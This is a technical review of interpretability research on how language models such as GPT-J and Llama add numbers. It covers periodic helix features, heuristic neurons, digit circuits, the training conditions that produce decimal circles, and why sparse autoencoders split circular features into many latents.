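About 700 neurons account for 80% of the neurons' direct effect on the answer, and 84% of these are in layer 19 or later. Each typically raises and lowers the logits of possible answers in a wave, often with the same period as its preactivation. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. These waves may explain the errors, because period 10 is most often the strongest period in the final logits, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also get high scores. The logits also slope downwards as the numbers increase, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

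Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether GPT-J forgets to carry. If it did, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to ten or more. They found no such excess in a statistical test and concluded that the carry hypothesis is false. A non-significant result cannot prove that, but GPT-J made several hundred errors of this type, so a strong link to carrying would probably have shown up.

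### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how MLPs 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not find the step that multiplies the terms.

The neuron fits show why this is hard. In these layers, a typical preactivation is mainly a wave in a plus a wave in b, and a sum of two waves isn't a product. Since GPT-J's MLPs have no gates, a and b have to interact in the non-linear function, which can happen in more than one way. For two waves of equal size,

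cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2·cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2)

A neuron that sets negative values of this expression to zero responds to half the summed angle, as in the Pizza algorithm. GPT-J might work this way, use something closer to the Clock's products, or combine the two. The helix of a+b would look much the same in each case. The trace is therefore good evidence that GPT-J adds with periodic features, but it does not show that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm specifically.

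The evidence is even weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix of a+b has less effect on the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model's gated MLPs may be the reason. A gated MLP can multiply two quantities directly, so Llama is also a good model in which to look for the missing step.

### Llama adds months as ordinary numbers

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with twelve positions and could find the answer by moving six positions on from August.

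Llama's errors are one sign that it computes the ordinary sum first and then converts it to a month. It always named the right month when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If it were just moving around a circle of months, going from December to January should be no harder than any other move. Converting a sum such as 14 into 2 is an extra step that can go wrong.

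The researchers then found where the model does the addition. When they replaced the starting month in the last token's vector with one from another prompt just before the MLP of layer 18, the answer changed accordingly in nearly every case. Just after this MLP, the replacement worked about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now transfer the answer itself. The last token still had no clear circle of months at this stage, and probes could find one reliably only in layers 22 to 25.

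Transfers between tasks give stronger evidence. Copying the relevant part of the vector from "6 + 8 =" into a months question made Llama answer "February". At layer 18 this worked in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it was about as accurate as Llama's normal answers. Copying the other way, from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, produced 14. These reverse transfers gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, if answers that were 100 too high are counted as correct, and never raised the probability of a month's name. Transfers from questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave 3 and 15, even though the answer to both questions is March.

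When Llama named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the transfer still produced the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

The answers that were 100 too high also fit the circular representation. The transfers raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and these two numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small.

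### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues searched layer 18 for neurons whose output directions overlap strongly with the subspace that determines the sum, and found 28 among the layer's 14,336. Questions about months involved 16 of the 28, and questions about weekdays involved 15. The researchers tested Llama's addition both with these neurons switched off and with only these neurons active in the layer's MLP. In the second test, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably misses some neurons with long periods.

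Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. No neuron has a period of 12, even when the question is about months. The neuron's output on the circle with the same period is an arrow with a fixed direction and a length set by the activation. The arrows of all neurons with the same period add up to one that points at the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the combined arrows should point to 2 on the circles of period 5, 10 and 20, and to "even" on the parity axis.

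The gates provide the multiplication that was missing from the GPT-J trace. In Llama, the activation of a neuron is

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the vector entering the MLP, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. In the months, weekday and hours tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons show a "split" pattern, in which one factor depends on the starting point and the other on the number to add. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor is high for hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00. The second is high when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven. Their product is therefore large for certain sums that are also one more than a multiple of five.

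If both factors were pure waves with the same period, their product would be

cos(wa)·cos(wb) = ½·cos(w(a+b)) + ½·cos(w(a−b))

The first term is the wave in the sum that the Clock needs. The neurons together have to cancel the second term, for instance by subtracting a product of two sines. In the example that Feucht and colleagues plot, the real neurons' arrows add up to the correct direction, so the unwanted parts apparently cancel.

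This fills only part of the gap in the GPT-J trace. In plain sums such as 27 + 35, none of the 28 neurons has a split pattern, because both factors depend on both numbers. The researchers suggest that Llama has already partly combined the two numbers before this MLP. The results don't show how later layers turn 14 into February or how GPT-J adds without gates.

The steering experiments have a similar limit, because they needed circles ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for that reason.

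### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of neurons very differently. It argues that language models have no general procedure for arithmetic and rely on many simple rules, each of which favours some answers for some inputs. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly favours the correct answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Many such small contributions would together make 158 the most likely answer.

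Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using single-token numbers and all four basic operations. In Llama 3 8B, they found that 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5% of each layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They checked whether the prompts that most activated each neuron matched patterns such as an even first number, a result in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. If at least about 60% of the prompts matched a pattern, they assigned the neuron to it. They could classify 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operation this way.

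Two experiments tested whether the patterns matter:

- Switching off all neurons with one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the pattern. The loss was smaller on other prompts.
- For individual prompts, switching off neurons whose patterns fit the prompt did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with other patterns.

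Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the correct logit. They take the model's imperfect accuracy as a sign that it lacks a real algorithm. This argument is weak because a Clock with imprecise circles would make mistakes too.

The experiments also do not rule out the Clock, because a wave can look like a rule once a neuron cuts off part of it. The table shows this for four idealised neurons that apply ReLU to a wave with a negative offset. Here s is the sum a+b, which runs from 0 to 198.

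| Preactivation | The neuron is active when | Matching heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| cos(2πs/2) | s is even | even result |
| cos(2π(s−4)/5) − 0.5 | s leaves remainder 4 on division by 5 | result with a given remainder |
| cos(2π(s−65)/100) − 0.8 | s is from 55 to 75 or from 155 to 175 | result in a given range |
| cos(2πa/10) + cos(2πb/10) − 1.9 | a and b both end in 0 | pattern in both numbers |

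Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula includes a linear term, which could remove the second range in the third row. Both studies also included GPT-J. Its important neurons seem to fit both descriptions, although neither study checked whether the same neurons pass both tests.

The two accounts still differ on whether the neurons' phases must be coordinated. A Clock needs this coordination so that the useful parts of the neurons' outputs add up and the rest cancels, but a collection of independent rules doesn't. The arrows of Llama's 28 neurons are evidence of coordination, at least in one layer. However, about 9% of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons fit no recognisable pattern, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits lose about a quarter of the performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some of the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study have patterns unlike any they found in GPT-J. Periodic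 features therefore probably explain many of the heuristics, but perhaps not all. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a larger mechanism.

### Circuits for separate digits

Baeumel and colleagues argue that models add the units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of MLP neurons. They gave four models three-digit additions without carries and used a statistic called the Fisher score to find each group. A neuron gets a high score for the units if its activation distinguishes well between unit additions, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2.

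They tested the groups by replacing their activations with those from another problem. In 347 + 231 = 578, for example, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer on addition problems, at the score threshold that worked best for each group.

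| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The groups are only partly separate. In Llama 3 8B, exchanging the units group raised the probability of the intended answer by 30.9 percentage points, but it also added 10.6 points to the probability of the answer in which both the units and the tens had changed. The groups are also large. Together they contained, on average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer of this model, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

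Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small sample, they found that the units group included a neuron for even results and the hundreds group included one for results from 900 to 999. The same reasoning applies to circles, since periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit and neurons with these periods would therefore score high for the units.

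### Carries as a test

Adding digits and adding angles give the same result in sums without carries, so distinguishing the two methods requires sums with carries. To add 47 and 15 digit by digit, the model must carry 1 to the tens. On a circle of period 100, adding the angles needs no separate carry step, because 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 15 is at 54 degrees, which add to 223.2 degrees, the position of 62.

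Baeumel and colleagues also tested swaps in which the new units produced a carry, such as replacing the units group's activations in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 347 + 415 = 762. The answer could become 572, with the tens unchanged, or 582, with the carry added. Across such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability. They conclude that other parts of the model probably handle carries.

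The result moderately favours separate digits over a continuous angle as the source of the tens in Llama. Suppose the tens came from a continuous angle, and the exchange set the last digit to 2 but left the period-100 circle at 78. The answer should then be 582, because 82 is the nearest number to 78 that ends in 2. If the last digit instead fell by less than five, for example from 8 to 5, the nearest number would keep its tens digit. With random digits these two cases are about equally common, so a continuous angle would produce many more carry-like answers than seem to have occurred in the experiment. The evidence is only moderate because a units group this large may include neurons with longer periods, and moving the period-100 circle part of the way from 78 to 62 would also favour 572.

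GPT-J's errors are some evidence for the opposite view, because failing to carry does not seem to explain why some of its answers are 10 too low. The two results come from different models, which may add differently.

### Attention or MLPs

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their frequency filters that attention mainly determines remainders, while MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer. But in GPT-J and Llama, the MLPs seem to do the addition on every circle, including the short-period ones that determine remainders.

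The two methods measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' filters remove waves from a component's output regardless of where the model computed them. GPT-J has five late attention heads that take the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering attention's output would remove remainders that MLPs had computed, making attention appear to be their source.

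The filters might also have damaged the input to the MLPs. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its final logits, so when early heads copy 15 and 93 to the last token, the copies may partly lie in the directions the filter removes. The MLPs would then have less information about the last digits of the numbers they add.

These explanations are untested, and GPT-2-XL may work differently, especially after fine-tuning on addition. Filtering only the early or only the late heads of GPT-J would be a useful check. The best evidence so far for the MLPs comes from Feucht and colleagues, who could transfer the two inputs just before one MLP and the result just after it.

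### Models with one token per digit

Kantamneni and Tegmark note that models that split numbers into digits, such as Gemma 2, must add in a modified way. These models also write their answers one digit at a time. If the sum is 578, Llama 3 has to produce the whole number in one step, whereas Gemma 2 has to produce only the 5 at the equals sign and can compute the 7 and the 8 later, so it doesn't need a helix of the whole sum at that position.

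Baeumel and colleagues found this difference in Gemma 2 9B. At the equals sign, between 70% and 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer they examined were sensitive to the hundreds. Layers 28 to 31 were the only ones where a large group was sensitive to the tens, and no neuron passed the threshold for the units. The model may use the tens in those layers to predict a carry.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead for carries. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the hundreds receive a carry regardless of the units. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether the hundreds receive a carry depends on the units. A model that ignores the units has to guess between 3 and 4 as the first digit. When Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B were about to write the first digit, linear probes could identify the units digit of the answer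 less than 24% of the time, but did better on the tens digit. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered all three digits well.

The researchers calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma's accuracy was 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral's was 94.6% and 97.5%. The close match is partly accidental, because the calculation treats all column sums from 0 to 18 as equally likely. With random digits, 10% of pairs add to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy. Three of the four measured accuracies are higher, which suggests that the models get some information from the units digits.

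Controlled problems provide better evidence for a short lookahead. Both models did well when the tens digits determined the carry, but made many more errors when those digits added up to 9. Llama 3 had the same weakness with six-digit numbers, which it splits into two three-digit tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds to the thousands, and accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on such problems. Using three-digit tokens therefore only moves the weakness to the boundary between tokens.

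These results don't show whether a model that receives numbers one digit at a time uses circles to add each column. It could add two digits on a circle of period 10, with the carry as one extra step of 36 degrees, but it could also look up the sum in a table of the hundred possible digit pairs. Nikankin and colleagues likewise warn that their conclusions may not hold for such models.

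## Training experiments on where the periodic structure comes from

To find out why models represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, researchers have trained new models on different text, or with different optimizers, tokenizers and number bases, and checked which changes remove the periodic structure. Probing or intervening on a model that is already trained can't explain why the circles formed.

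### GPT-2 without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues trained a second GPT-2-XL on their addition problems, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones. It reached 94.44% accuracy after 500 passes through the data, while the fine-tuned model reached 99.74% after 50. Neither its number embeddings nor its layers' outputs had peaks at short periods. All its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct one, as expected from a model that estimates the size of the sum without working out the last digit separately.

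The researchers then trained GPT-2-small in the same way, and it reached only 53.95%. When they kept the pretrained token embeddings fixed and started all the other weights from random values, the model learned much faster and reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

The pretrained embeddings contain something useful for addition, but the experiment doesn't show that the circles are the useful part. The embeddings also group numbers by size, and freezing them means the model doesn't have to learn hundreds of number vectors from 27,400 examples. GPT-2 also uses its embedding matrix to produce logits, so the frozen embeddings may have supplied an output format as well. Repeating the experiment with the short periods filtered out of the embeddings would test the circles directly, but Zhou and colleagues did not report such a control.

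### What the model learns from text

Fu and colleagues looked for the source of the structure in ordinary text. They retrained their 300-million-parameter transformer, which uses Llama 3's tokenizer, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text under conditions that each removed some of the information about numbers:

- **Swapped numbers.** The words stay in place, but a run of numbers from other documents replaces the numbers in each sequence. The numbers still follow one another realistically but no longer fit the words around them.
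- **Isolated numbers.** The text stays the same, but the model processes it in separate segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens each. With one per segment, no number can affect how the model processes another.
- **Short context.** The model sees only separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. With two tokens, it can learn only which token tends to follow which.
- **Resampled numbers.** A random draw replaces every number. Each number stays as common as before but has no connection to the words or numbers around it.

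The table shows how well a linear probe could then read the last digit from the number embeddings. A κ of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
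| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Resampled numbers | chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after each of these changes, even resampling, probably because the model still has to learn how common each number is. When the numbers are random draws, the best prediction is always their overall frequency, so the model needs only one direction along which common numbers have higher values. That direction would have the same peaks as the counts of each number in the text, and would carry as little information about the last digit as those counts do.

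The words around a number contain a good deal of information about its last digit, since the probe was still right about half the time with one number per segment. This may be because people use round numbers for estimates and exact ones for dates or measurements. Nearby numbers add more information, since κ rose to 77.2 with up to eight numbers per segment. But the segments limit number tokens, and a number above 999 has several, so isolating the tokens also splits up long numbers. This may account for some of the loss.

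Even with the original text, the probe did worse on remainders modulo 5 (κ = 63.5) than on last digits, although the last digit determines the remainder. This may be because a linear classifier for remainders modulo 5 has to group 2 with 7, which are on opposite sides of a period-10 circle. This model therefore probably had a clear period-10 circle and a weaker period-5 one. The larger pretrained models had nearly perfect scores on both tasks.

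The peaks and the probe's accuracy increased gradually during training, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original and resampled models on additions with six and nine digits, and the original model learned much faster. The peaks can't explain this difference, because both models had them. Readable remainders may have helped the original model, but resampling also removed all the other information about numbers from the text.

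### Optimizer and architecture

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and compared three architectures. They trained each with two optimizers, AdamW, the usual choice, and Muon, a newer alternative. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Mamba-2, like Gated DeltaNet, is a modern recurrent network.

| Architecture | κ at T = 10 with Muon | κ at T = 10 with AdamW |
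|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The spectra were nearly identical in all six cases. Muon made the last digit easier to read in two architectures and slightly harder in Mamba-2, so neither optimizer is better in general.

The LSTM, whose embeddings had peaks but no readable remainders, did no better with 4 layers than with 12. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised κ from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit. They also made the scatter among numbers with the same last digit less uneven across directions. The ratio of its largest to smallest spread fell from 8,569 to 1,048, so the noisiest directions hid less of the periodic signal. Fu and colleagues don't explain why residual connections have this effect.

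### Addition as the only training data

A model can also learn decimal circles without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights only on addition problems. Some models learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, which take up several tokens. Others added only numbers whose total was at most 999, so every number and answer was a single token. There are only about 500,000 such problems, and each appeared roughly 1,000 times in training.

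With nine-digit sums, both optimizers produced sharp peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. A circular probe similar to Levy and Geva's identified the last digit 84% of the time.

With single-token sums, the peaks varied between runs, and the remainders could be read only at near-chance accuracy, 11% for the circular probe. Whether the models learned to add also depended on the run. With AdamW, one model grokked, while another never learned to solve new sums. The successful model shows that a network can learn to add single-token numbers without readable decimal remainders in its embeddings.

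Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens when a sum is longer than one token. In 347,805 + 251,430 = 599,235, the last token of the answer comes from 805 + 430 = 1,235. The model has to write 235 and carry 1 to the next token. Each token of the answer therefore follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

so the numbers wrap around after 999. In single-token sums the total never goes past 999, and nothing in the data indicates where the numbers should wrap around.

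This explains why circles are useful, but not fully why their periods are 2, 5 and 10. A wave that completes 37 turns in 1,000 steps also fits addition modulo 1,000, and the networks trained with a modulus of 113 used arbitrary frequencies like this. Fu and colleagues argue that a strong signal at period 1,000 carries over to the periods that divide it. But for 1,000 numbers, the harmonics of period 1,000 include every frequency in the spectrum, so a strong signal at that period need not produce peaks at 2, 5 and 10. Remainders from division by small numbers might be easier to learn, since there are only ten possible last digits but 1,000 possible tokens.

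The researchers also trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The periodic structure appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token. The second tokenizer's vocabulary has about a thousand times as many number tokens, so each one appears far less often in training, which may also help explain why the structure didn't appear.

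These results fit what Zhou and colleagues found when they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on addition problems whose answers were also all single tokens and never wrapped around. They concluded that pretraining is crucial for this method of addition, but that is too general. The nine-digit experiments show that a model can develop decimal circles from arithmetic alone if its numbers span several tokens.

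The two studies' results partly differ. GPT-2-XL solved most new sums and missed the rest by at most 2, whereas some models in the later study failed to generalize at all. The studies also aren't independent, since all four people who worked on the GPT-2 experiments also worked on the later study.

### Other number bases

If the periods come from the way people write numbers, another base should produce other periods. Fu and colleagues tested this with six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16:

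| Base | Factors with no common divisor | Remainders the probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 5 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 and 5 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none | none |

The researchers explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In base 10, a model can find the last digit of a sum from two smaller, independent calculations, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. Base 15 allows the same split with 3 and 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, any two of its factors greater than 1 are both even, so the calculation can't be split this way. The base-16 model's peaks were at arbitrary frequencies.

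The theorem alone doesn't predict the failure in base 16. A sum's parity still depends only on the parities of the two numbers, so a feature of period 2 would work there too. It would be less useful, because the model has to compute a larger remainder anyway, and that remainder already determines parity. Three bases are also a small sample. The explanation predicts that base 14 will behave like base 10, and base 9 like base 16.

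The split into 2 and 5 also appears in a model trained to multiply. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a model given ordinary fine-tuning with one trained by implicit chain of thought, which starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. In the final layer of the second model, the ten digits form a prism with two pentagonal ends. The even digits lie on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, and digits that differ by five, such as 2 and 7, face each other. A digit's position along the prism gives its parity, and its position around the prism gives its remainder modulo 5. The model given ordinary fine-tuning shows no obvious pattern.

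### A theory based on co-occurrence

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how circles can arise from text. They start with simple word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. The relevant quantity for words i and j is approximately

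M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together, and P(i)·P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that these models learn the strongest patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in the table of all such values.

Suppose that the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one month, and the patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. With the year running from x = −1 to x = 1, the coordinates of a month are, apart from a common factor,

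[a₁·cos(πx), a₁·sin(πx), a₂·cos(2πx), a₂·sin(2πx), …]

If the association fades exponentially with the interval, the size of the nth wave for a large number of words is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly it fades. For σ = 1, which corresponds to half a year, the first wave is nearly twice as large as the second. The wave that repeats once a year therefore dominates, and its cosine and sine place the months on a circle.

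For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory predicts an open curve instead of a circle. For places, it predicts something like a curved map. Karkada and colleagues found that word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of language models match these predictions well.

The researchers deleted the co-occurrence values for all pairs of months from the Wikipedia table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months on a circle in the right order. They left out May because it has other meanings. Other seasonal words make up for the missing values, since the time of year affects many words at once. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August".

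The theory has not been tested on integers in the same way. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of a sequence that doesn't wrap around, but their tests cover months, years and places. They use the words "one" to "seventeen" only as a control, to show that words unrelated to the seasons don't help recover the circle of months. Years are written as integers, but the theory treats them as points in time and gives no special role to decades.

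The formula for open sequences would not produce the decimal peaks if it were applied directly to the integers. For the numbers 0 to 999 with σ = 1, a wave of period 10 would be less than 1% of the size of the slowest wave, and waves with slightly different periods would be nearly the same size as the period-10 wave. A peak at period 10 would require the associations between numbers to have a decimal pattern themselves, for instance if 20 were more closely associated with 30 than with 29.

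Fu and colleagues' results suggest that text does contain such associations. Word2vec, trained on the same web text as their transformer, reached a κ of 29.3 for the last digit, and a method that works directly from a table much like M reached 27.1. Pairs of words therefore contain some information about last digits, but less than a transformer can extract. When the transformer saw one number at a time, the surrounding words were enough to recover part of the structure, as in the experiment with the deleted month–month values.

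### Building the circles into a model

If circles are useful for arithmetic, a model that has them from the start should learn faster. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replace every number in a text with a single token and compute its embedding from a formula. For a whole number x with up to three digits, the embedding contains

[cos(2πx/10), sin(2πx/10), cos(2πx/100), sin(2πx/100), cos(2πx/1000), sin(2πx/1000)]

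with zeros in the remaining coordinates, and the model adds this to a learned vector that marks the token as a number. Decimal places use periods of 1, 0.1 and so on. To produce an answer, the model compares two coordinates of its final vector with ten points on a circle for each digit. It can therefore write all the digits in one step. The input circles represent the whole number as a continuous angle, while the output circles represent separate digits.

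Zhou and colleagues trained small versions of Llama 3.2 from random weights on arithmetic alone. For addition of six-digit numbers with decimal places, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while the usual formats needed 64 times as many (409,600). The table gives accuracies with larger training sets.

| Number format | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
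| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

xVal represents each number by scaling one fixed vector, so all numbers lie on a line. Its failure is consistent with the finding that GPT-J's linear representation of numbers was too imprecise for exact addition.

Besides its circles, FoNE differs from the usual formats by using one token per number, lining up the digits and writing the whole answer in one step. A better test of the circles is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of FoNE with a version that stored each digit directly, so that 567 became the coordinates 5, 6 and 7. This version reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE exceeded that after six. The circles therefore made training much faster, but a model can add almost as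 accurately without them.

Adding periods based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference, but using only periods based on 5 reduced addition accuracy to less than 2%. This failure is mainly due to missing information, since 2 and 7 have the same position on a circle of period 5, so it doesn't show that decimal periods are the best ones for computation.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that FoNE is unsuitable as a general number format, although it agrees that waves make addition a simple operation on each circle. Multiplication is harder because adding two numbers' angles doesn't give the angle of their product. To find the last digit of 7 × 8 on a period-10 circle, a model would have to rotate by the angle of 7 eight times. It therefore needs to know the number 8 itself and can't just rotate once by the angle of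 8.

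## Why a sparse autoencoder splits a circle into many latents

Suppose a model places the last digits of numbers on one circle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's vectors may still use ten separate latents for the digits 0 to 9, or one latent for every number. This split can come from how an SAE rebuilds a vector and from what its training loss penalises, even if the model doesn't store digits or numbers separately.

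### What the loss penalises

For a vector x, a standard SAE minimises the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, which uses the sum of the activations in place of the number of active latents:

‖x − Σ aᵢ·vᵢ‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Each latent i has a decoder direction vᵢ of length 1, encoder weights eᵢ and an offset bᵢ. The length is fixed because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Most SAEs also add a constant vector, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. TopK SAEs, another common design, keep only the k largest activations instead of using a penalty.

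A latent's activation can't be negative and its direction is fixed, so two perpendicular latents can reach only the quarter of the plane between them. A circle around the origin therefore needs at least three latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about larger groups of latents, whose combined output is confined to a cone because their activations are non-negative.

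### The cost of covering a circle

The calculation below is the author's own, as are the later ones without a named source. Take a circle of radius 1 and n decoder directions spaced evenly around it, with an angle d = 2π/n between neighbours. A point at an angle t past one direction lies between that direction and the next. To reconstruct it exactly, these two latents need the activations

sin(d − t)/sin d and sin t/sin d

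Their sum is cos(t − d/2)/cos(d/2). It equals 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and is highest halfway between two of them. The average over the whole circle is

average L1 cost = 2·tan(d/2)/d

| Latents | Spacing | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 1.654 | 2 |
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 1.009 |

The penalty can't fall below 1, because the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they produce. On a continuous circle, adding latents therefore always reduces the penalty, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Each doubling of n cuts the excess over 1 to roughly a quarter. In practice, training also shortens the reconstruction of x slightly to reduce the penalty, which changes the values but not their order.

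In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version for points spread evenly over a sphere in two or more dimensions. A set of perpendicular directions can reconstruct every point, but adding any new direction in the same space strictly lowers the best achievable loss, as long as λ is not too large. In two dimensions, the penalty shortens the reconstruction by λ along each axis, because their loss uses half the squared error. For a point on the diagonal, the remaining error is λ·√2 long and points along the diagonal. Activating a new latent lowers the loss when the error along its direction exceeds λ, as it does here for a diagonal latent.

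In the proof, the activations are optimized separately for each point and can be negative. A real SAE has to compute its activations with a simple encoder, so it can't do better and usually does worse. The proof also depends on the L1 penalty, so it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

A limit on active latents can force a split in another way. If at most k latents may be active on a feature with m dimensions, and k is smaller than m, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of latents needed is at least

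C·(t/ε)^((m−k)/k)

where t is the feature's radius, ε the largest permitted error and C a constant. For a circle with one active latent, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. With non-negative activations, an error of at most 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and an error of at most 1% takes 315. Once two or more latents may be active, this argument no longer requires the circle to split.

### Ten digits instead of a continuous circle

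Last digits occupy only ten points on the circle of period 10, so using more than ten latents doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty any further. Averaged over these points, the penalty is 1.263 with four evenly spaced latents and 1.118 with five latents aimed at the even digits. With ten latents, each aimed at one digit, the penalty is exactly 1 and only one latent is active at a time.

The encoder can produce these activations with a threshold. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the vector for 8 has a component of 0.809 along the direction of 7. If the latent for 7 multiplies the component along its own direction by 5.24 and subtracts 4.24, it gets an activation of 1 for 7 and 0 for 6 and 8. The other digits give negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. However, when the latent is active, it also multiplies any noise along this direction by 5.24.

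An encoder of this kind can't achieve the losses in the table on a continuous circle. With eight latents, if the threshold switches each latent off at its neighbours' directions, two adjacent latents each have an activation of 0.74 halfway between them instead of the correct 0.54, so the reconstructed vector is too long. An SAE therefore fits ten separate points better than a continuous circle, both in loss and in what its encoder can compute.

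### Why parity takes two latents

On the helix's parity axis, even numbers are at +1 and odd numbers are at −1. A single latent can add the positive direction for even numbers but can't subtract it for odd numbers, so the SAE needs a second latent that points the opposite way. Exactly one of the two is active for any number.

In principle, the decoder bias could avoid this. If it placed every vector at −1, a single latent with an activation of 2 could move the even numbers to +1. But the bias also applies to words and punctuation, which have no parity, so the SAE would need more latents to cancel it there.

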